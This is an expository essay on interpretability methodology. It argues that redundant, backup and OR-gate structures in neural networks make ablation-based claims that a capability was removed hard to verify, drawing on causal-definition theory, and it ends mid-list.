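# Redundancy and overdetermination as obstacles to verifying that a capability was removed from a neural network

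## What a removal claim says and how ablation is used to support it

Capability removal is the attempt to change a trained neural network so that it loses a skill such as writing code, a body of knowledge such as the text of a copyrighted novel, or a single fact about a private person. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons: European and Californian law lets people demand deletion of their data, models can reproduce copyrighted books, and a model that knows enough biology could help someone make a weapon. The most straightforward solution would be to train a new network without the offending material, but for a large model this usually costs too much. Researchers instead delete parts of the existing network or adjust its weights (the numbers that training sets), and then try to show that the capability is gone.

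Showing that a capability was removed is difficult because a network may have more than one way of producing the same behaviour. If one is deleted, another may still work or may start working. The networks discussed here are mostly language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this design as a running sum. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total is called the residual stream.

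Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently, and each adds its own output to the stream. An MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron") is a block of simple units, or neurons, that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Leaving out some normalisation steps:

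$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\Big(x_0 + \sum_i h_i + \sum_j m_j\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, the $h_i$ are the outputs of the heads and the $m_j$ those of the MLP layers.

Deleting a single term $h_i$ from the formula may change the later terms as well, because every later component computes its output from the stream. Information stays in the stream until some component cancels it, and any later component can use it, not only those in the next layer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that the number of paths between two units grows exponentially with the number of layers between them.

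### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Researchers have argued for years about which replacement to use.

Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is the simplest method. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant, and they found the results noisy in practice. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. Their task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Every such sentence repeats one name,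 and averaging over them would have preserved that information, which is part of the solution, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it has on a different text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues with the argument that replacing the output with zeros or a mean pushes the network too far from any state it could really be in. Mueller repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a state that no input produces.

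Resample ablation is also a form of patching: running a network on one input while giving a component the activation it has on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's output, say that of one MLP layer, with the saved one.
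3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other MLP layers.

Layers that move the answer are involved in recalling where the landmark is. The choice of prompts decides what the experiment can find. Activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out the places where the model represents the language of the text, and might leave the recall of the fact alone. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the prompts behind it. Direction matters as well, since patching a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) and the reverse (denoising) test different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts six choices that fix an ablation method:

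- how finely one divides up the network
- which type of component one ablates
- what value one puts in its place
- at which token positions
- whether the change destroys the signal or restores it
- whether one ablates the set of interest or everything outside it

"We ablated it" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment.

Researchers use these tools to find circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They scored it by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The intact model has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name a higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

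The usual tests of a circuit are necessity (performance falls without it) and sufficiency (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). Neither shows that the circuit is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and compared the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with that of ablating another task's. With circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. The circuits shared most of their parts. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, though the neurons varied a lot from one example to the next. A behaviour can therefore collapse after an ablation because the ablation damaged components that many tasks need.

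### Unlearning and knowledge editing

Unlearning changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on some material, the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, the negative log-probability it gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, on the idea that this roughly reverses the original training. Zhang and colleagues found that it soon wrecks the model. The loss has no upper limit, and each step keeps pushing with about the same force even on examples the model no longer gets right, until the output is gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

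$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the changed model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, the average runs over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the ratio falls, so does the push, and the damage comes on far more slowly. Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the inside of the network. As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe it, RMU steers the activations at one layer towards a fixed random vector when the text comes from the forget set, and holds them near their old values on other data. None of these objectives mentions the machinery behind the answer. Gradient ascent and NPO score an output probability, RMU scores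 activations, and a model can do well on either with much of that machinery intact.

Knowledge editing replaces one association with another, so that a model might place the Colosseum in Paris. Editors make a small, targeted change to the weights or train the model on substitute answers. Xu and colleagues hold that an edit supports a claim of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association. Some methods leave parts of the network unchanged by design. PISCES, which they review, alters the directions in MLP layers that correspond to a concept, and its implementation does not change the attention weights.

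### Three claims that are easy to confuse

After any of these interventions, a researcher might want to say one of three things:

- This set of components contributes to the behaviour.
- The behaviour no longer appears on these tests.
- The network can no longer produce the behaviour.

Work on programming ability by Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, is a good case for keeping them apart, because the experiment has a proper control. They scored every parameter in the transformer layers of three models by its importance for predicting code, took the top-scoring fraction, dropped those that also scored high on Wikipedia text, and set the rest to zero. As a control they zeroed equally many other parameters of similar size. With a cut-off at the top 0.5%, the scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, were these:

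| Model | Intact | Code parameters zeroed | Control parameters zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 48.8 | 0.0 | 47.0 |

This is strong evidence that the chosen parameters contribute to coding, though not to coding alone, since the larger Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, also fell from 81.5 to 18.0. The zeros show that the behaviour is absent on HumanEval with one attempt per problem, but they provide very little evidence about whether the models can no longer code. The main text reports no attempt to bring the ability back, for example by further training. Kum and colleagues did not need to try this, because they were asking whether the same parameters remain a good target after compression or fine-tuning. But they also write that the ablation "removes code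 generation", which a reader could easily take as a stronger claim than the data support.

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, describe common practice as running the edited model on held-out prompts, checking that the target skill is gone and the others survive, and releasing the model. More tests would help, but they prove that no finite, deterministic test of inputs and outputs can certify removal over a continuous range of inputs. Any finite set of test points leaves a gap, and three extra neurons can produce a narrow spike that is positive inside the gap and zero everywhere else. A network with the spike gives the same answer on every test as one without it, yet the skill survives in the gap. In one network they built, a grid of 40,401 inputs and 300 random ones all indicated removal, but a mathematical solver found an input on which the skill survived.

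The theorem does not cover randomised testing or methods that inspect the weights. Such pockets were also rare and tiny in the small trained networks they searched. They found three, in networks with four or five inputs, and each covered less than about two millionths of the input space. For a language model, a whole style of prompt that nobody thought to try is probably a bigger practical concern than a microscopic gap. Uddin and colleagues can prove removal with solvers and related methods, but only in small networks and for exactly defined skills.

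Even a guarantee over all inputs would cover only the network as it stands. Removal here means that nothing in the network produces the behaviour over a stated range of inputs, interventions and further training. Without a stated range, the claim could not hold, because a network that has never seen code can learn to program with enough training. It is useful to compare the network with a never-taught model, which is trained in the same way but without the material to be forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for results that come close to this standard. They note that many benchmarks reward a model for failing to give the reference answer. A model that refuses every question would score perfectly on these benchmarks, whereas a never-taught model would sometimes guess partly right. Suppression means that the behaviour no longer appears but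 what produces it is still in the network.

### The usual inference

Written out, the reasoning from an ablation or edit to a claim of removal goes like this:

1. The behaviour ran through component set S.
2. Researchers deleted or changed S.
3. The behaviour is absent on the tests.
4. Therefore the capability is gone.

All three premises can be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion follows only if no other route to the behaviour exists in the network or can become active, a premise that is easy to leave unstated. If the researchers changed S without removing it, the change must also have destroyed the old route. Experiments on S alone cannot rule out other routes, because those would lie in the rest of the network.

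A lamp has two switches wired in parallel, so current reaches the bulb if either one is on. Switch A is on and switch B is off. Removing A cuts off the current and the lamp goes dark, but turning on B would light it again, so it would be wrong to conclude that the lamp can never light. If both switches had been on, removing A would have changed nothing, and someone might have wrongly concluded that A had never powered the lamp. If A had only been taped in the off position, with B off, removing the tape would bring the light back.

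The inference can fail in a network in the same three ways:

- Another route is already active, so the behaviour survives the loss of S on any input where that route is enough, including inputs that the tests leave out.
- A dormant route becomes active once S is gone, or later, under conditions that the tests did not include.
- The edit only blocks the original route, and the model stops giving an answer that it still encodes, which is the possibility that Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, set out to test for.

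## When the but-for test fails: overdetermination, preemption and actual causes

Ablating a component tests whether a behaviour would have occurred without it. Courts apply the same test when they decide whether an act caused an injury. A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on it in 1973. In Mueller's summary of that theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Lewis later held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, because C is also a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E.

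The definitions below concern actual causes, which are the causes of one particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. In a neural network, such an event is the output on one input. Circuit studies usually average over many inputs, so a component they report may be an actual cause of the output on some inputs but not on others.

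### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In one version of the story, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have been enough to break it. Neither throw is a but-for cause, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes are active at once and each is enough for the outcome.

In the other version, Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's accurate throw arrives after the bottle has broken. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and stops a second sufficient cause from acting. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test again, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. This is a worse result for the test than its failure with simultaneous hits, where someone might accept that the cause is somehow spread over both throws. With preemption, hardly anyone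 doubts that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

Testing the two throws together identifies the pair as a cause in both versions, because the bottle survives if neither child throws. In the preemption version, this wrongly treats Billy's throw the same as Suzy's. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit, or a woman with good credit, which it would not have checked. Testing gender and credit together counts both as causes, though her credit played no part in the decision.

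### Structural equations and two toy networks

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution starts with a causal model, which has two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model set the exogenous variables, and each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from the other variables. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

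A neural network fits this format unusually well because its equations are known. The input is the context, the components' outputs are endogenous variables, and an ablation is an intervention.

Two toy networks are enough to compare the definitions. Each has components A and B and an output Y, all of them either on (1) or off (0), and in both of them

$$Y = \max(A, B)$$

so that Y is on if A or B is on. In the *parallel network* the input sets A and B separately, and on the input of interest both are on. In the *backup network* the input sets only A, and B comes on only if A is off:

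$$B = 1 - A$$

On the input of interest A is on, B is off and Y is on.

Deleting A leaves Y on in both networks, because B is already on in the parallel network and turns on in the backup network once A is deleted. A is therefore not a but-for cause of Y in either network.

The backup network corresponds to the preemption story, assuming that Billy throws. A stands for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and B stands for Billy's rock hitting it. The variables for the hits are necessary because, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both versions of the story have the same equation and, as Halpern points out, nothing in the model distinguishes Suzy from Billy.

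### The NESS test

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a legal test that Richard Wright later developed under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports that Wright contrasts this "weak" necessity with the "strong" necessity of the but-for test. An event can be weakly necessary even if the outcome would have occurred without it, through a different set.

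In the parallel network, A's being on is enough for Y by itself. Removing it leaves the empty set, which doesn't guarantee Y because some inputs leave both components off. So A is a cause, and so is B. In the backup network, the set {A on, B off} is enough for Y. Without "A on", only "B off" remains, which isn't enough because, with B held off, Y goes off on every input that leaves A off. So A is a cause here too. B's being off is not a cause, because "A on" is enough without it.

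The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". Suppose Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison acts. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning qualifies as a cause. Wright's answer was that the poison counts only if Victoria was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking are still sufficient without that condition, because anyone who drinks the poisoned tea dies from the poison or from something earlier.

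Halpern's own repair requires a set to be *strongly* sufficient, meaning that it stays enough for the outcome when one adds any other events that actually occurred and holds them fixed. One such event is that Victoria did not die at the moment when the poison would have killed her. With that held fixed, drinking poisoned tea no longer guarantees her death, and the poisoning drops out. The resulting "causal NESS test" has four conditions:

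- Every event in the set occurred (NT1).
- The set is strongly sufficient for the outcome (NT2).
- The set without the candidate cause is not strongly sufficient (NT3).
- No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the first three conditions (NT4).

The verdicts on the two toy networks stay the same under this stricter test.

### Three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions take a candidate cause $X = x$, an outcome $\varphi$ and a context, and have three conditions:

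- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually occur.
- AC2: the outcome depends on $X$ in a sense that differs between the versions.
- AC3: no smaller part of $X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2. Otherwise dropping a lit cigarette *and sneezing* could count as the cause of a fire.

In the original version AC2 has two parts. Part (a) is a but-for test in an altered situation. One may choose a set $W$ of other variables and give them any values $w$. The candidate passes if, for some such choice, changing $X$ to another value $x'$ prevents the outcome:

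$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

The brackets list the interventions, and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not occur. Part (a) alone would wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause, because whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy if Suzy does not throw. Part (b) prevents this by requiring that the outcome still occur with $X$ at its actual value and $W$ at $w$, even if one puts any of the remaining variables back to their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit. If Suzy does not throw and one holds Billy's rock at "does not hit", the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails part (b).

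The updated version makes part (b) stricter by requiring that the outcome also occur when one alters only some of the variables in $W$. An example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted the change. One man loads a gun that a second man never fires, while a third loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death, because one may suppose that the second man fires and the third does not. Under the updated definition, one must also consider the case in which only the third man's action changes. In that case nobody fires and the prisoner lives, so loading the unfired gun is no longer a cause.

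The modified version simplifies all this. One may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them to anything else. With $w^*$ for the actual values of $W$, AC2 becomes

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^*]\;\neg\varphi$$

and part (b) is no longer needed, since putting $X$ and $W$ at the values they already have changes nothing.

In the parallel network, the original and updated definitions allow B to be switched off as the contingency. Y then depends on A. If A is off, Y goes off. If A is on, Y stays on whether or not B is returned to its actual value. So A is a cause, and by the same argument so is B. The modified definition doesn't allow B to be switched off, because B is actually on. With B held on, Y stays on whether A is on or off, so A alone is not a cause. Switching off both turns Y off, but switching off only one does not, so the cause is the pair {A, B},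 and A and B are each part of it.

In the backup network, B is actually off, so even the modified definition allows freezing it at 0. With B frozen, deleting A turns Y off. A is therefore a cause by itself, even though deleting A without freezing B leaves Y on. The original and updated definitions also count A as a cause, under the same contingency.

| Test | A in the parallel network | A in the backup network |
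|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Causal NESS | Cause | Cause |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | Cause | Cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Part of the cause {A, B} | Cause |

The modified definition is useful for networks because it alone distinguishes components that work together from components that duplicate each other. If Y needs both A and B, all three versions count each as a cause on its own. If either one is enough, the other two versions still do, but the modified version does not.

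B is not a cause in the backup network under any test in the table. That seems right, since B did nothing on that input. But a complete list of a behaviour's actual causes can therefore omit a component that would produce the behaviour if the active one were removed.

The verdicts also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern considers a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started, the same structure as the parallel network. He adds variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. Both events occur, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, none of the three variables can start the fire, so the lightning counts as a cause by itself even under the modified definition. Two studies of the same computation might therefore reach different verdicts without either being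 mistaken if one uses whole attention heads as its variables and the other uses individual neurons.

### Degree of responsibility

Under the original definition, every voter for the winner of an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, exactly as in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a measure that tells these cases apart. They give a cause the degree of responsibility

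$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election each winning vote is already decisive, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters would have to switch first, which gives 1/6.

With two parallel routes to a behaviour, the behaviour depends on either route only after the other is switched off, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With three routes each gets 1/3, and with $n$ routes $1/n$. Each route could still produce the behaviour alone, so a low degree does not mean that a route is weak.

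The measure is harder to apply to preemption. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2, because one change (Billy does not throw) makes the bottle's breaking depend on her throw. But holding Billy's rock at "does not hit", its actual value, requires no change, so the bare formula would give her a degree of 1. They discuss ruling out this setting as unreasonable, since Billy's aim is supposed to be perfect. In the backup network, the bare formula gives A a degree of 1 for the same reason, even though removing A has no effect on Y. The measure is therefore useful for counting parallel routes but unreliable for detecting a backup.

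### Rival definitions

Philosophers and computer scientists have not settled on any of these definitions. Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Researchers usually test a definition by looking for a story in which it conflicts with common sense, and they have found such stories for every prominent candidate.

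Christopher Hitchcock's 2001 definition of actual causation examines one causal path at a time and freezes everything off that path at its actual value. It handles preemption well but fails when one component feeds two others, either of which is enough for the output. Switching off the shared source turns off the output, so the source is a but-for cause. Yet when each path is tested alone, the frozen component on the other path keeps the output on, so the definition does not count the source as a cause. An experimenter who cuts one path at a time in a neural network and freezes the rest could make the same mistake.

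Ned Hall's account requires the variables along the path to keep their actual values in the altered situation. This is too strict when two people vote "yes", one "yes" is enough, and a machine counts the votes. Testing either vote requires removing the other, which lowers the count from 2 to 1, so neither vote qualifies as a cause.

Other objections concern what the equations leave out. A bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the equations match those of the parallel network, with "no poison" for A and "antidote" for B, so the original and updated definitions make the antidote a cause. The modified definition makes it only part of a cause. Halpern responded by ranking situations by how normal they are and allowing only contingencies at least as normal as what actually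 happened. It is not obvious what "normal" should mean for a neuron, so this repair may be hard to apply to neural networks.

Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens have built definitions that combine dependence with production, the idea that a cause must bring about its effect through an active process. Beckers has also returned to NESS-style sufficient sets. Halpern's definition holds some variables at their actual values and counts something as a cause if the effect depends on it under at least one choice of those variables, however far-fetched. Urbaniak and colleagues also hold variables fixed, but they replace the yes-or-no verdict with a weighted average over the choices. A man who drops a match beside a petrol pump should get more of the blame for the fire than if the match had landed far away and lit the tail of a squirrel that then ran to the pump.

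They also want to reduce computation, because an exact search has to go through sets of candidate causes and sets of variables to freeze, and the number of both grows exponentially. In their benchmark, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while their sampling method still picked out the right causes 85% of the time with 89 variables. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, extended exact search under the modified definition to 28 variables. They searched for causes among a network's yes-or-no inputs, not its components, and 68.7% of the predictions they studied had more than one minimal cause. Even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 144 attention heads, so for now the definitions are more useful for reasoning about experiments than for computing actual causes in whole language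 models.

### How interpretability inherits the problem

Mueller argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual theory of causation along with its faults. Most causal methods change one component and measure the output, which is a but-for test. They should therefore systematically miss redundant causes, and nobody knows how many they miss or what kind.

Mueller's main example is a pair of neurons that both excite a third, B, whose activation levels off. Suppose that B's activation is a logistic function of its total input, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and that the total is −4 with neither neuron active and rises by 8 for each active neuron. B's activation is then about 0.02 with neither active, 0.98 with one and 1.00 with both. When both are active, ablating either one lowers B's activation by less than 0.02, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would probably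 discard both. The two might also look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries even if one responds to geographical terms and the other to political ones. More varied inputs could reveal the difference.

Mueller suggests that preemption is easier to investigate, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others start to matter. As an example of preemption, Mueller cites the backup attention heads that Wang and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small. Mueller also writes that a simple ablation would reveal the preempting component and miss only the backup, which is true when the backup makes up for only part of the loss. In the backup network, B takes over completely, so ablating A alone reveals neither.

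### Dependence does not pass along a chain

A second fault appears in chains of causes, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker who sees it, ducks and survives, the ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived had it never moved.

The backup network has the same structure. Ablating A corresponds to the boulder falling, and B's activation corresponds to the ducking. B depends on what happens to A, and once A is ablated the output Y depends on B, yet Y does not depend on A. So "A affects B" and "B affects the output" do not together imply that ablating A will affect the output.

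Mueller cites conditions from Halpern under which dependence passes from A through B to C. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and B must lie on every path from A to C. Single neurons are unlikely to meet either condition, because many neurons feed into B at once and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer could lie on every path, but it is too coarse to explain much.

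Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier work had traced how the model continues numbered lists, keeping only the parts that affected its final answer. In the resulting circuit, a layer 3 feature that responds to succession (3 after 2, 4 after 3) had nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target and found detectors for single numbers in the first layer, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. The first search had excluded these because their effect on the final answer was too small. Mueller recommends keeping some components that matter only locally, although this makes circuits larger and harder to read.

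### Objections, and what researchers have found since

Mueller argues that single ablations may not miss causes at random. If networks encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds in particular. This is Mueller's answer to the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. Missing a duplicate is also a bigger problem for removing a behaviour than for explaining it.

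A better objection is that rocks and bottles are all-or-nothing, while networks are graded. In 2000, Lewis himself redefined causation as influence on how an effect occurs, not only on whether it does. On this view a redundant neuron still counts as a partial cause. Mueller replies that the partial effect can be tiny, as it is for the pair of neurons that saturate B, and that researchers usually apply a threshold to sort components into those inside the circuit and those outside it, which makes the classification all-or-nothing again. Mueller grants that several causes in a network often add up, and then each has a measurable effect. But the graded view fails where a downstream component saturates or a backup compensates.

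Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that a component may play a causal role even if ablating it has no effect, but doubts that this is a deep difficulty. If a grease fire and a lightning strike both hit a house, we can't go back and test whether either alone would have burned it down. With a language model, researchers can rerun the same input as often as they like with different parts removed. Yetman adds that every science that tests causes by intervening on complex systems, including neuroscience, faces overdetermination. This is a good defence of the method in principle, but in practice researchers still have to choose which parts to remove together, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

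How much this matters depends on how common redundancy is in real models. In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found preemption and general evidence of redundancy, such as the success of pruning (deleting many weights with little loss of performance). But it was unclear whether large models contain groups of components in which some would perform a task as well as the whole group.

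In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers zeroed all six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The median was 4.99, whereas zeroing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. When they instead kept the six, plus four neurons that are active on most kinds of text, and zeroed all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, the median was 0.053.

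Removing any one of the six neurons, however, does almost no damage, and the disruption becomes substantial only when several are removed together. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it does resemble the 11–0 election more than the two rocks, because it takes several votes to change the outcome. This is strong evidence that ablating neurons one at a time can miss a group that matters. It is less certain that this is overdetermination in the strict sense, because the neurons are in different layers. A later one could in principle respond to the loss of an earlier one, which would be closer to preemption.

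*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a language model whose feed-forward units compute explicit logical operations. One readable unit distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating its output changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes the small effect to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training spreads each feature over many units, and ablating a block of units did more damage than the single ablations combined. It recommends removing the feature's direction in activation space, which removes the feature from all those units at once.

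## OR gates and interaction effects: what single ablations leave out

Ablating components one at a time can miss duplicates. The reverse experiment starts from a run in which the behaviour is absent and restores one component's working activation. Comparing the two experiments reveals some of the duplicates that ablation alone misses.

### Noising and denoising

Noising and denoising both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising patches a component's corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the component is needed. Denoising patches its clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two experiments are not symmetric and use logic gates to show why.

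Suppose that components A and B both feed a component C. A and B are on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. An AND gate makes C active only if both inputs are on, an OR gate makes it active if at least one is on, and an adder gives the sum. The value of C is then:

| Gate | Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | A noised (A = 0, B = 1) | A denoised (A = 1, B = 0) | Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) |
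|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adder | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The effect of noising A is the difference between the first two columns of numbers, and the effect of denoising A is the difference between the last two. At an OR gate, noising A has no effect because B is still on, while denoising A raises C from 0 to 1. At an AND gate, noising A lowers C from 1 to 0, but denoising A has no effect because B is still off. At an adder, noising and denoising A both change C. The results for B are the same.

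Zero ablation and mean ablation also change one component in a clean run, so they miss OR gates for the same reason as noising.

Denoising can also miss components that a circuit depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects everything computed before it. A component can therefore pass the denoising test and still depend on many earlier components.

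Denoising also fails to reveal a dormant backup. In the backup network from the previous section, B is off on the clean input, so copying B's clean activation into another run restores nothing.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in a circuit

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes whole circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Each gate consists of a receiving component and the edges leading into it, which are connections that carry other components' outputs. Cutting one edge of an AND gate nearly eliminates the receiver's effect on the model's output. At an OR gate, the effect remains until every edge is cut. At an ADDER gate, each cut removes part of the effect.

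Their toy model shows how a network could build such gates from ordinary parts. Two attention heads each output 1, and $x$ is the sum of their outputs. With $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, a standard activation function, the gates are

$$\text{AND: } \text{ReLU}(x-1) \qquad\qquad \text{OR: } 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The OR version reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as one head is active, so the second head adds nothing. The same saturation occurs in Mueller's example of two neurons that excite a third.

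Chen and colleagues draw two corollaries:

1. Noising can recover every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but not every edge of the OR gates. Denoising can recover every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but not every edge of the AND gates.
2. The smallest set of edges with the best faithfulness contains all the AND and ADDER edges and any one edge of each OR gate. The smallest set with the best completeness contains all the OR and ADDER edges and any one edge of each AND gate.

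In the NeurIPS version, Chen and colleagues credit the first point to Heimersheim and Nanda and keep only the second as a corollary.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. One edge is enough to activate an OR gate, so adding a second doesn't increase faithfulness, and any method that selects for small circuits will leave the second edge out.

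Completeness measures whether the circuit contains everything that matters for the task. Wang and colleagues originally required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same components are knocked out of both. Chen and colleagues use a simpler test, in which they delete the circuit from the model and measure how much the output changes. If the circuit contains only one edge of an OR gate, the other edges remain in the model and keep the receiver active. Turning the receiver off requires deleting all of them. A circuit can therefore explain very well how a model performs a task but omit edges that must be deleted to remove the capability.

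How much of an OR gate a noising search finds depends on the search method:

- Greedy search tests the edges one after another and leaves out those that seem not to matter. It cuts the first OR edge, sees no change and discards it. When it cuts the second, the output collapses, so it keeps that one. The order of the search decides which edge survives.
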